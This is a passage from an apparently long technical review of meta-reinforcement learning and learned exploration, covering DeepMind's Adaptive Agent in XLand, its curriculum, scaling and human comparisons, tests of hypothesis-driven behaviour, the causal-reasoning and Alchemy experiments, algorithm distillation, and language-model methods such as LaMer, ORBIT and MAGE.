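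Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves. This method beat PLR in four environments, including a simplified version of XLand. They did not test AdA's last-attempt error, so their result suggests only that AdA's curriculum could be better. The score could also be misleading in meta-RL. A perfect agent succeeds on its first attempt at the simplified Wrong Pair Disappears half the time, so a task it has already mastered would get the highest possible score.

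### Starting from a smaller teacher

For its first 4 billion steps, AdA also learns from a teacher, an agent with 23 million transformer parameters already trained from scratch. AdA chooses its own actions, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each possible action after the same history. An extra training loss, based on KL divergence, moves AdA's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

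The largest networks needed help from a teacher. In a version of AdA trained partly on two-player tasks, a network with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch. With a teacher, the larger network did clearly better.

Distillation may ease the chicken-and-egg problem, because the student can copy a teacher that already explores. The team's explanation is instead that a network learning from scratch forms poor internal representations early on and never fully recovers. One experiment favours this explanation, because a student the same size as its teacher ended up well ahead of it, even counting the teacher's experience as part of the student's. The teacher had learned to explore by itself, so help with exploration can't be the whole benefit.

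### Memory, network size and the number of tasks

The team scored agents on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, using the reward from the last attempt relative to that of an agent fine-tuned on those tasks. These are the main remaining comparisons, with network sizes in transformer parameters:

| What varied | Network | Task pool | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, or Transformer-XL | Same total size (76M) | 25 billion | 50 billion | The plain network failed to adapt; attention recovered most of the gap |
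| Network size | 6M to 265M | 25 billion | 75 billion | Larger networks scored higher |
| Memory reach, 600 to 4,200 steps | 23M | 200 million | 25 billion | Longer memories scored higher |
| Number of training tasks | 23M and 75M | 200 million or 25 billion | 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for the larger network |
| Maximum attempts per training block, 6 or 24 | 23M | 200 million | 50 billion | Training with 24 greatly improved later attempts |

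The settings differ from row to row, and the team warns against comparing scores between experiments. Most comparisons also used only one training run per setting. To check whether chance could explain the differences, the team trained the 23M network from five random starting points and found a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score. This is reassuring given how unreliable training was in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't show that larger networks train as reliably.

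An agent's score on its last attempt depends on how well it explored, remembered what it found and used it. A plain recurrent network must compress everything into a fixed-size hidden state, whereas attention lets an agent look up the moment when two objects combined. The plain network may have explored well and forgotten the results, or it may never have learned to explore because it couldn't use what it found, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

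Larger networks and longer memories helped most when the agent had many attempts, so they improved adaptation more than first-attempt skill. Scores on the fifth attempt kept rising as the team extended the memory's reach from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five attempts last at most 1,500 steps, which the shorter memory should already have covered. Apparently it is easier for the network to access a stored step directly than to recover it from what later steps retain. However, Najar and colleagues point out that attention over the full history takes more and more computation as the number of attempts grows.

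The benefits of size also depend on the computing budget. When every network had the same total computation, the one with 57M parameters did best. The 265M network could train for only 5 billion steps on that budget, 4 billion of them with the teacher. When the team counted only the computation for updating the weights, excluding that for generating experience, larger networks still did better.

A large pool of tasks makes it harder to succeed by memorising solutions, but the variety of tasks matters too. When the team trained agents in a single empty room, with the usual range of goals and rules, performance fell once networks grew beyond 42M parameters. In varied terrain, performance kept rising up to 75M parameters, the largest network compared. The two groups of agents also had different teachers, so terrain may not account for all of the difference.

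The number of attempts in training affects exploration most directly, because information is more useful when the agent has more attempts to use it. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Training with up to 24 raised scores on later attempts even without a longer memory, but a longer memory alone did not help. The team concludes that longer blocks teach better strategies for exploring and for refining a solution. Agents with both a longer memory and more attempts in training kept improving in blocks lasting more than half an hour.

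### Later versions

DeepMind did not release XLand, and few academic groups could afford five weeks on 64 TPUs. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built an open substitute, *XLand-MiniGrid*, that runs millions of steps per second. It has the same kind of goals, chains of production rules and dead ends, but in a two-dimensional grid. In their experiments, the agent could not see the goal or any of the rules.

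XLand-MiniGrid trained a simple RL² agent with a plain recurrent memory. After a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main single-player run, the agent was still far from optimal on the most varied set of tasks. In a separate test, agents did much worse on types of goal not seen in training, even with the simplest set of tasks. That much experience was therefore not enough by itself, which fits AdA's results with plain recurrent networks. The comparison is loose, however, because AdA can see its goal, while XLand-MiniGrid's agent had to infer its goal from reward.

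The same environment later supplied data for a different approach, training a network on records of other agents' learning. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) collected complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks, totalling 100 billion steps. Common methods that learn from such records generalised poorly to new and varied tasks. OmniRL, another large meta-trained agent, learns from huge numbers of randomly generated decision processes, but according to *ICR-RL* (2025) it works only in environments with discrete states and actions.

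DeepMind has since taken a different approach in simulated worlds with SIMA 2, presented in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The agent builds on the company's Gemini models and plays a range of 3D video games. It first learns from human demonstrations and can then practise in an unfamiliar game by trial and error, with feedback from Gemini. DeepMind can use the resulting experience to train the next version of the agent. This improvement happens in the outer loop, whereas AdA improves within a block. The Decoder reports that SIMA 2 still has limited memory and struggles with tasks that take many steps.

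## What the Adaptive Agent does in unfamiliar tasks, and whether it tests hypotheses

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA improves from one attempt to the next on most unfamiliar tasks, and calls the behaviour behind this "hypothesis-driven". The evidence for improvement is strong, but the claim that AdA tests hypotheses needs separate evidence, because an agent can get better at a task without testing any hypothesis about it.

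### Scores over one to thirteen attempts

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the training generator, with new terrain and new combinations of goals and rules, and on 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. Each block gave AdA 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts at a task. Its training blocks had at most six attempts, so blocks of 8 and 13 were new to it.

The score is again the reward from the last attempt relative to the reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means AdA did as well as this copy, which may be far from perfect. AdA's starting direction and choice of actions vary at random, so the team averaged results over 50 blocks for each combination of task and block length.

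AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of the generated tasks, and the gain from a second attempt was especially large. With a single attempt, it matched an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not reduced the skill stored in its weights.

A higher score can mean that AdA has learned more about the hidden rules or only that it has taken a shorter route, because it earns reward on every step while its goal is true. In a 300-step attempt, an agent that reaches the goal after 100 steps instead of 200 earns reward for 200 steps instead of 100. The rising scores show that AdA remembers earlier attempts and uses them, but they don't show what it learned.

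The team also looked for signs that AdA gives up reward to get information. AdA receives the number of remaining attempts as an input, so if it did this, its first-attempt scores should be lower in longer blocks. But those scores were almost identical in blocks of one attempt and blocks of eight.

This may be the best policy in XLand. In many of its tasks, the agent earns nothing until it finds the right combination of objects, so it loses no reward by searching. The team's other explanation is how training counted and discounted rewards. AdA's test results contain no sign of it giving up immediate reward for information, as networks learned to do in the bandit with the revealing arm.

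### The comparison with human players

The team compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 hand-made tasks. Each player first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. People's memories can't be reset between blocks of attempts, so each player met each task in only one block, of one, two, three, five or eight attempts. Every player had the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart, to limit how much learning one task helped with another. Technical problems ruined 3.4% of the 3,000 blocks, which left about 19 players for each combination of task and block length.

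Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both AdA and the players. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as the players did, especially over the first few attempts.

The score levels are harder to compare because the players reported lag, which may have slowed them down. The team therefore also divided each side's scores by that side's maximum. This removes the effect of lag on the overall level, but also any real difference in skill, so the rescaled curves show only how quickly each side approached its own best performance.

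Other conditions favoured the players. They could take as long as they liked to read the goal and the visible rules before each attempt, and they saw a much sharper image than AdA. "Human timescale" refers only to time within a block. If each of AdA's 100 billion training steps is one decision, its training amounts to roughly 400 years of play. The players had 23 practice tasks, plus a lifetime of handling objects.

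A few tasks were solved only by people or only by AdA. In Spacer Tool, two objects have to end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. People worked out that they could push the objects with a third one, but AdA did not. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In a version of Small Workstation with all the rules visible, the player has to combine eight objects on top of a high plateau, where a clumsy touch can knock one over the edge. Only AdA solved this task, probably because it requires such precise control. The result is weak evidence about exploration, since both people and AdA could see the rules.

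### Demonstrations and partners

AdA can also learn from watching a solution through its own camera. The team let a fine-tuned agent control the first attempt while AdA received its usual inputs, and AdA took control from the second attempt on. On the median hand-made task, this raised AdA's score at every later attempt, though not to the level of the demonstration. Demonstrations worked well for short routes and for solutions with one or two rules. With three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. Demonstrations by human experts gave similar results on six tasks, and even expert demonstrations didn't help AdA with Spacer Tool.

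A separate version of AdA, trained partly on cooperative two-player tasks, improved with more attempts on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. In some of these tasks, two copies learned within a block to divide the work, for example by passing objects to each other over a wall. The team also chose 216 tasks that one player could solve alone. On these, two copies of AdA scored much higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the work, but part of the difference could come from the random partner getting in the way or triggering a dead end.

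### Wrong Pair Disappears, from one attempt to the next

The team's most detailed example of exploration is Wrong Pair Disappears, a task in which one hidden rule creates the black cube AdA needs and another destroys the ingredients.

When a block has one or two attempts, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it either finds the solution or reaches the dead end. Once it has found the solution, it uses later attempts to refine it, collecting the right objects by a more efficient route and combining them correctly. By the eighth attempt, its reward is close to that of the fine-tuned agent. The team reports the same pattern in many of the other hand-made tasks.

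The published paths and videos are selected examples. The website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes its recordings as "common behavioural patterns" and warns that AdA doesn't behave this way in every block.

The blocks that begin with a dead end are the most informative, because AdA then has to switch to a combination it has never seen succeed. The team's averages combine both kinds of block, so they don't show how often AdA recovers from a failure on the next attempt.

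### Three grades of hypothesis testing

"Hypothesis-driven" could describe several abilities, which need different evidence:

1. *Systematic trial.* The agent tries possible solutions, remembers which ones failed, and doesn't repeat them.
2. *Diagnostic choice.* The agent picks the action whose outcome will best separate the remaining possibilities, even if that action is unlikely to solve the task by itself.
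3. *Represented alternatives.* The agent's memory holds the rival possibilities, and its choices depend on them.

A plumbing problem shows the difference between systematic trial and diagnostic choice. One of eight valves, each equally likely, feeds a leak, and a plumber can close any number of them to see whether the leak stops. Closing them one at a time, without repeats, is systematic trial, and it can take seven tests. A diagnostic choice is to close four at once, which halves the possibilities whatever the result. Repeating this with the remaining valves always finds the right one in three tests.

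*Information gain* measures this advantage. It is the uncertainty before a test minus the average uncertainty after it. With n equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ n bits, so the plumber starts with 3 bits. Closing one valve gains

3 − (⅛ × 0 + ⅞ × log₂ 7) ≈ 0.54 bits,

while closing four gains 3 − 2 = 1 bit. To show diagnostic choice, an agent would have to prefer tests of the second kind when both are available and cost the same. The calculation should count only differences that matter for reward.

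Hypothesis testing in the full sense means choosing an action because its outcome will distinguish between hypotheses about the task, and then acting on the result. An agent can make diagnostic choices without representing those hypotheses, for instance by following a fixed routine in the eleven-armed bandit. Behaviour alone can make hypothesis testing a more or less likely explanation, but confirming it requires examining the network's internals.

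### Which grade AdA reaches

AdA's behaviour in Wrong Pair Disappears looks like systematic trial. Its rising scores are weaker evidence for this, as another hand-made task illustrates. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, picking up one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per attempt. These are the chances of success for three simple strategies:

| Attempt | Choose at random every time | Repeat a success, otherwise choose at random | Never repeat a failure |
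|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A rising score rules out only the agent with no memory, because an agent that ignores its failures also improves, and by the eighth attempt it does almost as well as one that learns from them. The strategies differ most on the third attempt. The clearest way to distinguish them would be to measure how often the agent returns to a sphere it has already tried without success, but the team does not report this.

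The four Same Signature tasks provide better evidence that AdA responds to what it finds. They share the same terrain, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so AdA cannot tell them apart at the start. In the task solved by bringing together two objects of the same colour, AdA tries different objects to find the right rule. After a demonstration, it triggers that rule immediately, so its search is not a fixed routine.

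One navigation task is evidence that AdA doesn't try options systematically. AdA has to reach a yellow cube, which it can see at the start but loses sight of on the way. The path then forks, with the yellow cube to the right and a black cube to the left. AdA tends to go left for several attempts in a row, earning nothing each time. It does much better on the same task when the goal is the black cube. The team suspects that training gave it a preference for black cubes or for objects on its left. A single demonstration is enough to overcome this, so AdA can evidently remember the right-hand path once it has seen it, but repeated failure on the left doesn't lead it to try the right.

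AdA therefore seems able to try options systematically in some tasks, but not reliably. Its results are weaker evidence about whether it chooses the most informative tests, because with only two candidate pairs, or three equally likely spheres, every untried option is equally informative. A suitable task would have a short list of possible rules and several experiments that differ in how well they distinguish between those rules. Researchers could then calculate the information gain of each experiment and check whether AdA prefers the more informative ones.

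To test whether AdA represents alternative rules, researchers would have to study its internal activity. They could train a small network to read from AdA's memory which rules are still possible. Even if this worked, it would not be enough, because even the untrained networks in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks kept a scrambled record of everything that had happened. Researchers would also have to alter AdA's memory, for instance by making a rejected rule look possible again, and see whether AdA goes back to testing that rule.

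*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports no measurements of information gain and no study of the network's internals. Outsiders can't easily do either without access to XLand. However, DeepMind researchers had already studied learned experimentation in simpler settings, where they knew every possible task and could calculate what each observation revealed.

### Learning to experiment on causes

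In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained RL²-style agents to investigate cause and effect. Each block had its own network of five variables. Every possible link between two variables had a strength of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 59,049 networks. The agent could never see one of the variables, which had no causes of its own.

Each block had four steps for gathering information and one for a quiz. On each of the first four steps, the agent chose a visible variable, set it to 5, and observed the others. In the quiz, the environment set a random visible variable to −5, and the agent saw which one. The agent then picked a variable and received that variable's value as its reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and picking at random while avoiding the variable set to −5 earns about 0. To do better, the agent has to know which variables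 affect which others.

An agent learns more by setting a variable than by observing it. Suppose a hidden variable raises both A and B, with a strength of 1, while A has no effect on B. When the agent only observes that A is 5, B averages 2.5, because a high A suggests that the hidden variable is high. If the agent sets A to 5 itself, A's value is no longer evidence about the hidden variable, and B averages 0. An agent that relied on the correlation would expect B to fall to −2.5 when the environment sets A to −5, and might wrongly avoid B.

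Dasgupta and colleagues trained eight copies of each agent, froze the weights, and tested them on 408 networks whose structure had not appeared in training. The agent that could set variables did marginally better overall than one that could only choose which cases to observe (p = 0.06). But it did clearly better when there was a hidden common cause (p = 10⁻⁵), which is where experiments should help. Even the agent that only observed earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵).

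In a further test, the quiz was about what would have happened on the last information step if the environment had set a different variable. An agent whose quiz had the same random disturbances as that step did better than one whose quiz had fresh disturbances (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵). The gain came from cases where two or more variables had the same expected value, so only the disturbances could distinguish them.

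These results are good evidence that the networks learned to draw causal conclusions, but the evidence that they learned to choose good experiments is weaker. Dasgupta and colleagues found that agents that chose their own variables during the information steps earned significantly more than versions that chose at random. But with four visible variables and four steps, choosing at random with repeats covers only 2.7 variables on average, and covers all four in just 9% of blocks. An agent could beat the random version by testing each variable once, in the same order every time.

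The comparison therefore suggests that the agent tries variables systematically, but doesn't establish that it chooses experiments to distinguish between hypotheses. A policy that tries each variable once in a fixed order would be a stronger baseline. Allowing only two or three steps would be an even better test, because the agent would have to use what it had already seen to decide which variable to leave out. The agent also wasn't penalized for experimenting, since the only reward in the information phase was a penalty for answering the quiz too early.

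### Alchemy: finding information without using it

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) found a much less capable learner in *Alchemy*, a game that requires more structured experiments. A block consists of ten one-minute attempts, and in each the agent has three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value (−3, −1, 1 or 15). The agent scores a stone's value by dropping it into a cauldron.

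The effects of the potions and the values of the stones make up a "chemistry", which stays the same for the whole block. There are 167,424 chemistries, but they share regularities. For example, the six potion colours always form the same three pairs, and the potions in a pair have opposite effects. If the red potion makes stones larger, the green one makes them smaller. An agent that has learned this can find out about two potions from one test.

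Wang and colleagues knew how the game generates chemistries, so they could build an "ideal observer". It keeps track of every chemistry that still fits the evidence and searches for the actions with the highest expected reward by the end of the current attempt. It doesn't plan across attempts, which would take too much computation, but one attempt usually rules out most chemistries anyway. A random heuristic, at the other extreme, dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15, banks it, and starts on the next.

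The learned agents were VMPO, which has a transformer memory, and IMPALA, which has a recurrent one. These are the average scores over 1,000 blocks:

| Agent | Score per block |
|---|---|
| Search with the chemistry known | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic game | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |

VMPO's score was only about 8% of the way from the random heuristic's to the ideal observer's, and IMPALA scored below the heuristic. The symbolic game replaces images and movement with a list of features and a simple choice of stone and potion. VMPO did no better in that version, so poor vision or motor control can't explain its failure.

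Wang and colleagues then made the kind of measurement that is missing for AdA. After each attempt, they calculated how many possibilities would remain for an ideal observer that had seen the results of VMPO's actions. The number fell sharply, so VMPO's actions had revealed most of the chemistry. But VMPO used as many potions in the last attempt as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer as it learned. VMPO was dipping stones more or less at random and did not use the information it uncovered.

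Random actions can also be informative, so high information gain is not enough to show that an agent is testing hypotheses. Its later choices must also depend on the results of its earlier actions. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared VMPO's choices with those of two artificial policies, only one of which used the fact that potions come in opposite pairs. VMPO's choices were closer to the policy that ignored the pairs, while the ideal observer's were closer to the one that used them.

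VMPO did much better when it received the ideal observer's list of remaining chemistries as an extra input. In the symbolic game, its score rose greatly, it used fewer potions in later attempts, and its choices began to fit the policy with opposite pairs. Another version, trained with the true chemistry as an input, came close to the ideal observer's score. Its actions revealed less about the chemistry, which makes sense because the chemistry was already given to it.

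The network could therefore act well on alternatives that were represented for it, but training on reward alone had not taught it to represent them itself. When Wang and colleagues also trained VMPO to predict the chemistry and to count the stones and potions of each kind, its score in the symbolic game approached the ideal observer's without any extra input during the test. Surprisingly, counting helped more than predicting the chemistry, so part of the original problem may have been that the network represented the visible objects poorly.

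Alchemy inspired the production rules in XLand 2.0, but the Adaptive Agents Team reports no Alchemy score for AdA. AdA differs from VMPO in scale, curriculum and learning algorithm, so VMPO's failure doesn't imply that AdA would fail too. But it does show that AdA's successes need closer analysis, because in a game where random dipping earns half of the best possible score, an agent can look competent while ignoring most of what it discovers.

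*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported significant improvements on the symbolic game from adding planning. Its agent learns a model of the game with a transformer and uses the model to search through possible actions during play. It therefore works out part of its strategy afresh in each block, whereas VMPO had to rely on the strategy stored in its weights during training.

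## Exploration in language models and other sequence models

The agents described so far learned to explore because exploring raised their own reward. A sequence model, a network trained to predict the next item in a series, can also learn to explore by imitating another agent. If its training data record that agent trying things, failing and improving, the model has to predict the agent's exploration too. Language models are sequence models of text, and since late 2025 several teams have trained them much as Duan and colleagues trained RL², with reward that spans several attempts at one task.

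### Copying another agent's learning history

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested exploration by copying. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many tasks at random and train a separate agent on each, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Save everything each agent observed, did and earned, from its first clumsy attempts to its last.
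3. Train one transformer to predict each action from the stretch of history before it.
4. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task with an empty context, which its own actions and their results then fill.

The training loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

summed over all steps of all the saved histories, where aₜ is the source agent's action, hₜ₋₁ the history before it and oₜ the current observation. The loss doesn't depend on whether an action paid off. If the source agents tried arm B first in 40% of their histories, a transformer that minimises the loss will also try B first 40% of the time, even if always trying it would earn more. The transformer should improve from one attempt to the next only because the source agents did. Laskin and colleagues say that it should "amortise" the source algorithm, so what gets stored in the weights is another agent's way of learning, with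 all its faults.

They tested the method on a bandit and four navigation tasks. In Dark Room, the agent starts in the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place for the whole block. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives only one reward per attempt. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The possible key and door positions give 6,561 different tasks, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. In Watermaze, the agent sees a 3D environment through a first-person camera and has to find a hidden platform.

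The transformer improved over successive attempts in all four tasks. It matched RL² in the three grid tasks and came within 13% of it in the Watermaze, although RL² had trained for a billion steps and the transformer had learned only from records. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer on records of experts that had already finished learning, it failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. The transformer also needed a context of two to four attempts to come close to the best possible performance, because shorter stretches of history contain too little improvement to copy.

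The transformer also learned from less experience than the source agents had needed. This is possible because a history that keeps only every tenth attempt shows faster progress than the source agent made, and a transformer trained on such histories can copy the faster pace.

In one ten-armed bandit experiment, the odd-numbered arms were the rewarding ones 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms were in the test. RL² did well on bandits like those in training but not on the reversed ones. The transformer, which had copied the UCB1 family of rules, did nearly as well as those rules on both. This is probably because RL² earned more reward in training by favouring odd arms, whereas UCB starts out treating all arms alike. Exploration learned by copying a general-purpose rule can therefore transfer better than exploration tuned to reward on one distribution.

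### Whether the copy learns or follows a shortcut

Critics doubted that these experiments show a transformer doing reinforcement learning in its context. In Dark Room, one successful attempt reveals the goal's location, and no goal is more than eight steps from the start. An agent could do almost as well as a learning algorithm by returning to where an earlier attempt earned reward, or wandering if none had. This strategy requires no planning and no weighing of exploration against exploitation.

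The comparison with expert records doesn't rule this out. Experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no example of what to do after a failure. A transformer trained on them may pick a likely goal and keep walking to it.

Others replied that the transformer might use a shortcut and still have distilled some of the source algorithm, and pointed out that the Watermaze is a larger problem than a dark room. The reversed bandit also counts against the idea that the transformer had only memorised where rewards usually are. But a rule such as "stay with an arm that gives high rewards, otherwise try another" would also transfer to even-numbered arms. A more convincing test would be whether a transformer trained only to find goals could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

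The critics' second objection was that in a large or unpredictable environment, early evidence would drop out of the transformer's context before the agent had gathered enough to act on. The transformer can learn only from what is still in its context, which here meant the last few attempts. Laskin and colleagues also name long attempts as the main limitation of their method.

Unlike the language-model agents described below, the transformer was never rewarded during training for the results of its exploration. This matters for whether we can call that exploration instrumental.

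### LaMer: reward across attempts and written reflection

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the RL² objective to a language model. Their method, LaMer, trains the model on blocks of up to three attempts:

1. The model makes a first attempt at a task, choosing its actions by writing text.
2. If it succeeds, the block ends. If it fails, a prompt asks it to write a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
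3. The record of the attempt and the reflection go into the context, the task returns to the same starting state, and the model tries again.
4. The training algorithm credits each action with reward from its own attempt and from later ones. It credits each reflection with the reward from the next attempt.

For an action at step t of attempt n, the return is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ₍ₘ﹥ₙ₎ γ_traj^(m−n) g₀⁽ᵐ⁾.

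Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the full return of a later attempt m, and γ_traj is a separate discount factor between attempts, normally 0.6. If we ignore the discount within attempts, a failed first attempt followed by a success worth 1 gets a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it 0.

γ_traj determines how much the agent should give up to explore. Suppose it has two attempts. It can play to win both times, with a 40% chance of success in each, or spend the first attempt exploring, with no chance of success, and then succeed 90% of the time. Exploring raises the chance of succeeding at least once from 64% to 90%. But with γ_traj = 0.6, playing to win is worth slightly more, at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.544 against 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for exploring. With γ_traj = 0.9, exploring is worth more, at 0.81 against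 0.616. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best in two of their environments, while 0.9 worked better in MineSweeper.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. MineSweeper requires the player to work out where mines are hidden, and Webshop simulates shopping on a website. The main baseline, GiGPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several runs at the same task and reinforces the actions that did better. LaMer uses GiGPO too, but on whole blocks. To equalise the data, the baseline sampled 24 independent attempts per task, and LaMer sampled eight blocks of three. Reflexion is the untrained model with written reflections. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

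| Environment | Reflexion | Ordinary RL (GiGPO) | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hardly benefits from a second or third attempt, while LaMer gains a lot. However, an agent can gain from extra attempts without learning from its failures, just by doing something different each time. If every MineSweeper board were equally hard, an agent that won 44.1% of the time and remembered nothing would win at least once in three attempts on about 83% of boards, more than LaMer's 74.4%. Boards differ in difficulty, so this isn't a fair prediction for LaMer, but it means the rising scores alone can't show whether LaMer learns from its failures.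 Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's attempts were more varied than the ordinary agent's, which would help even without memory.

Better evidence that memory matters comes from changing what the agent keeps from earlier attempts. These are the success rates within three attempts:

| Kept in memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
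| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best everywhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that they give more concise and focused guidance. In Sokoban, the version without reflections did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so optimizing return across attempts wasn't enough there. Sokoban players can also see the whole board, so improvement must come from correcting bad plans rather than finding hidden information. The evidence for learned exploration therefore comes from MineSweeper and Webshop.

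In those two, LaMer did worse than the baseline on the first attempt. This is what we'd expect if it had learned to give up early success for information, which AdA showed no sign of doing. But the baseline could also have done better because it had more practice at first attempts. All 24 of its training attempts at each task were first attempts, compared with eight for LaMer.

Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer to harder and held-out tasks. When they added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, LaMer kept a lead of about 10 and 5 percentage points, respectively, at the hardest settings. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they trained on four kinds of chore and held out two. On chores that involve cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, against 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.8% for the untrained model. On chores with two objects,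 the figures were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. LaMer had a similar lead on some familiar chores, such as cleaning (90.2% against 67.9%), so it may just be better at chores in general. Cooling an object and putting it away is also similar to heating one, which was in the training set.

The method took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning, because the attempts in a block have to run one after another.

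### Transfer to games absent from training

A harder test of transfer is to train on some games and test on entirely different ones. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They used a method called ORBIT to train Qwen3 models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, then tested them on mazes and Mastermind, a game of deducing a hidden sequence.

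ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. It does not prompt the model to reflect, and the context holds the full record of three attempts. The reward for a block is the number of attempts that succeeded, with no discounting between attempts. The training algorithm runs four blocks on the same task and reinforces everything the model did in the blocks with above-average totals.

The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, with reward for one attempt at a time. These are the success rates on the third attempt for the version with 8 billion parameters:

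| Test game | Untrained model | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The most impressive result is on Mastermind, where ORBIT more than doubled the model's success rate while ordinary training slightly lowered it. Each attempt allows only three guesses, so a player starts the third attempt with feedback from six guesses. The success rates count only the third attempt, so an agent can't raise them just by having more chances, as it can with LaMer's measure. ORBIT also improved steadily from the first attempt to the third in both games, while the baseline levelled off or got worse.

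The evidence about exploration itself is weaker. Lin and colleagues counted how many new places the agent visited in the maze after failing. On the second attempt, the untrained model visited 1.64 new places on average, the ordinary agent 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. Ordinary training therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. ORBIT's larger advantage in Mastermind must come mostly from choosing more informative guesses or making better use of the answers, but we can't tell which from its success rate.

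In one maze example from Lin and colleagues, the model summarised two failed routes before its third attempt. On reaching a familiar junction, it wrote that it had previously gone up and would try right this time, and it then reached the goal. In the terms used for AdA, this is systematic trial, but here the model writes down the option it rejects. An agent's written reasoning may not determine its actions, but researchers could easily test this with a text memory by deleting the failed route from the record and seeing whether the agent tries it again.

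Larger models gained more, mainly on the third attempt. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better on first attempts, and sometimes worse, which Lin and colleagues say may reflect more early exploration. However, they compared sizes using the training checkpoint with the highest third-attempt success, which favours the third attempt over the first. They also report that the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model.

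### MAGE: learning about an opponent

Sometimes the unknown part of a task is another player. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on blocks of three games against the same opponent, without telling it which kind of opponent it faced. In Tic-Tac-Toe, some opponents searched ahead by simulating games, some preferred certain patterns and some played at random. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card version of poker, opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive. As in LaMer, the model wrote a reflection after each game.

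The reward is different, because MAGE rewards improvement from one attempt to the next:

ℛₙ = R(τₙ) − R(τₙ₋₁), with R(τ₀) = 0,

where R(τₙ) is the reward earned in attempt n. Over three attempts, the differences add up to R(τ₃), so only the last attempt counts towards the total. An agent that wins, loses and wins again gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the same as one that loses twice and then wins. Early attempts are therefore free for exploring, much as they are for Norman and Clune's explore policy. In practice, Yang and colleagues also discounted later attempts by 0.6, so the terms don't cancel exactly and early wins still have some influence on training.

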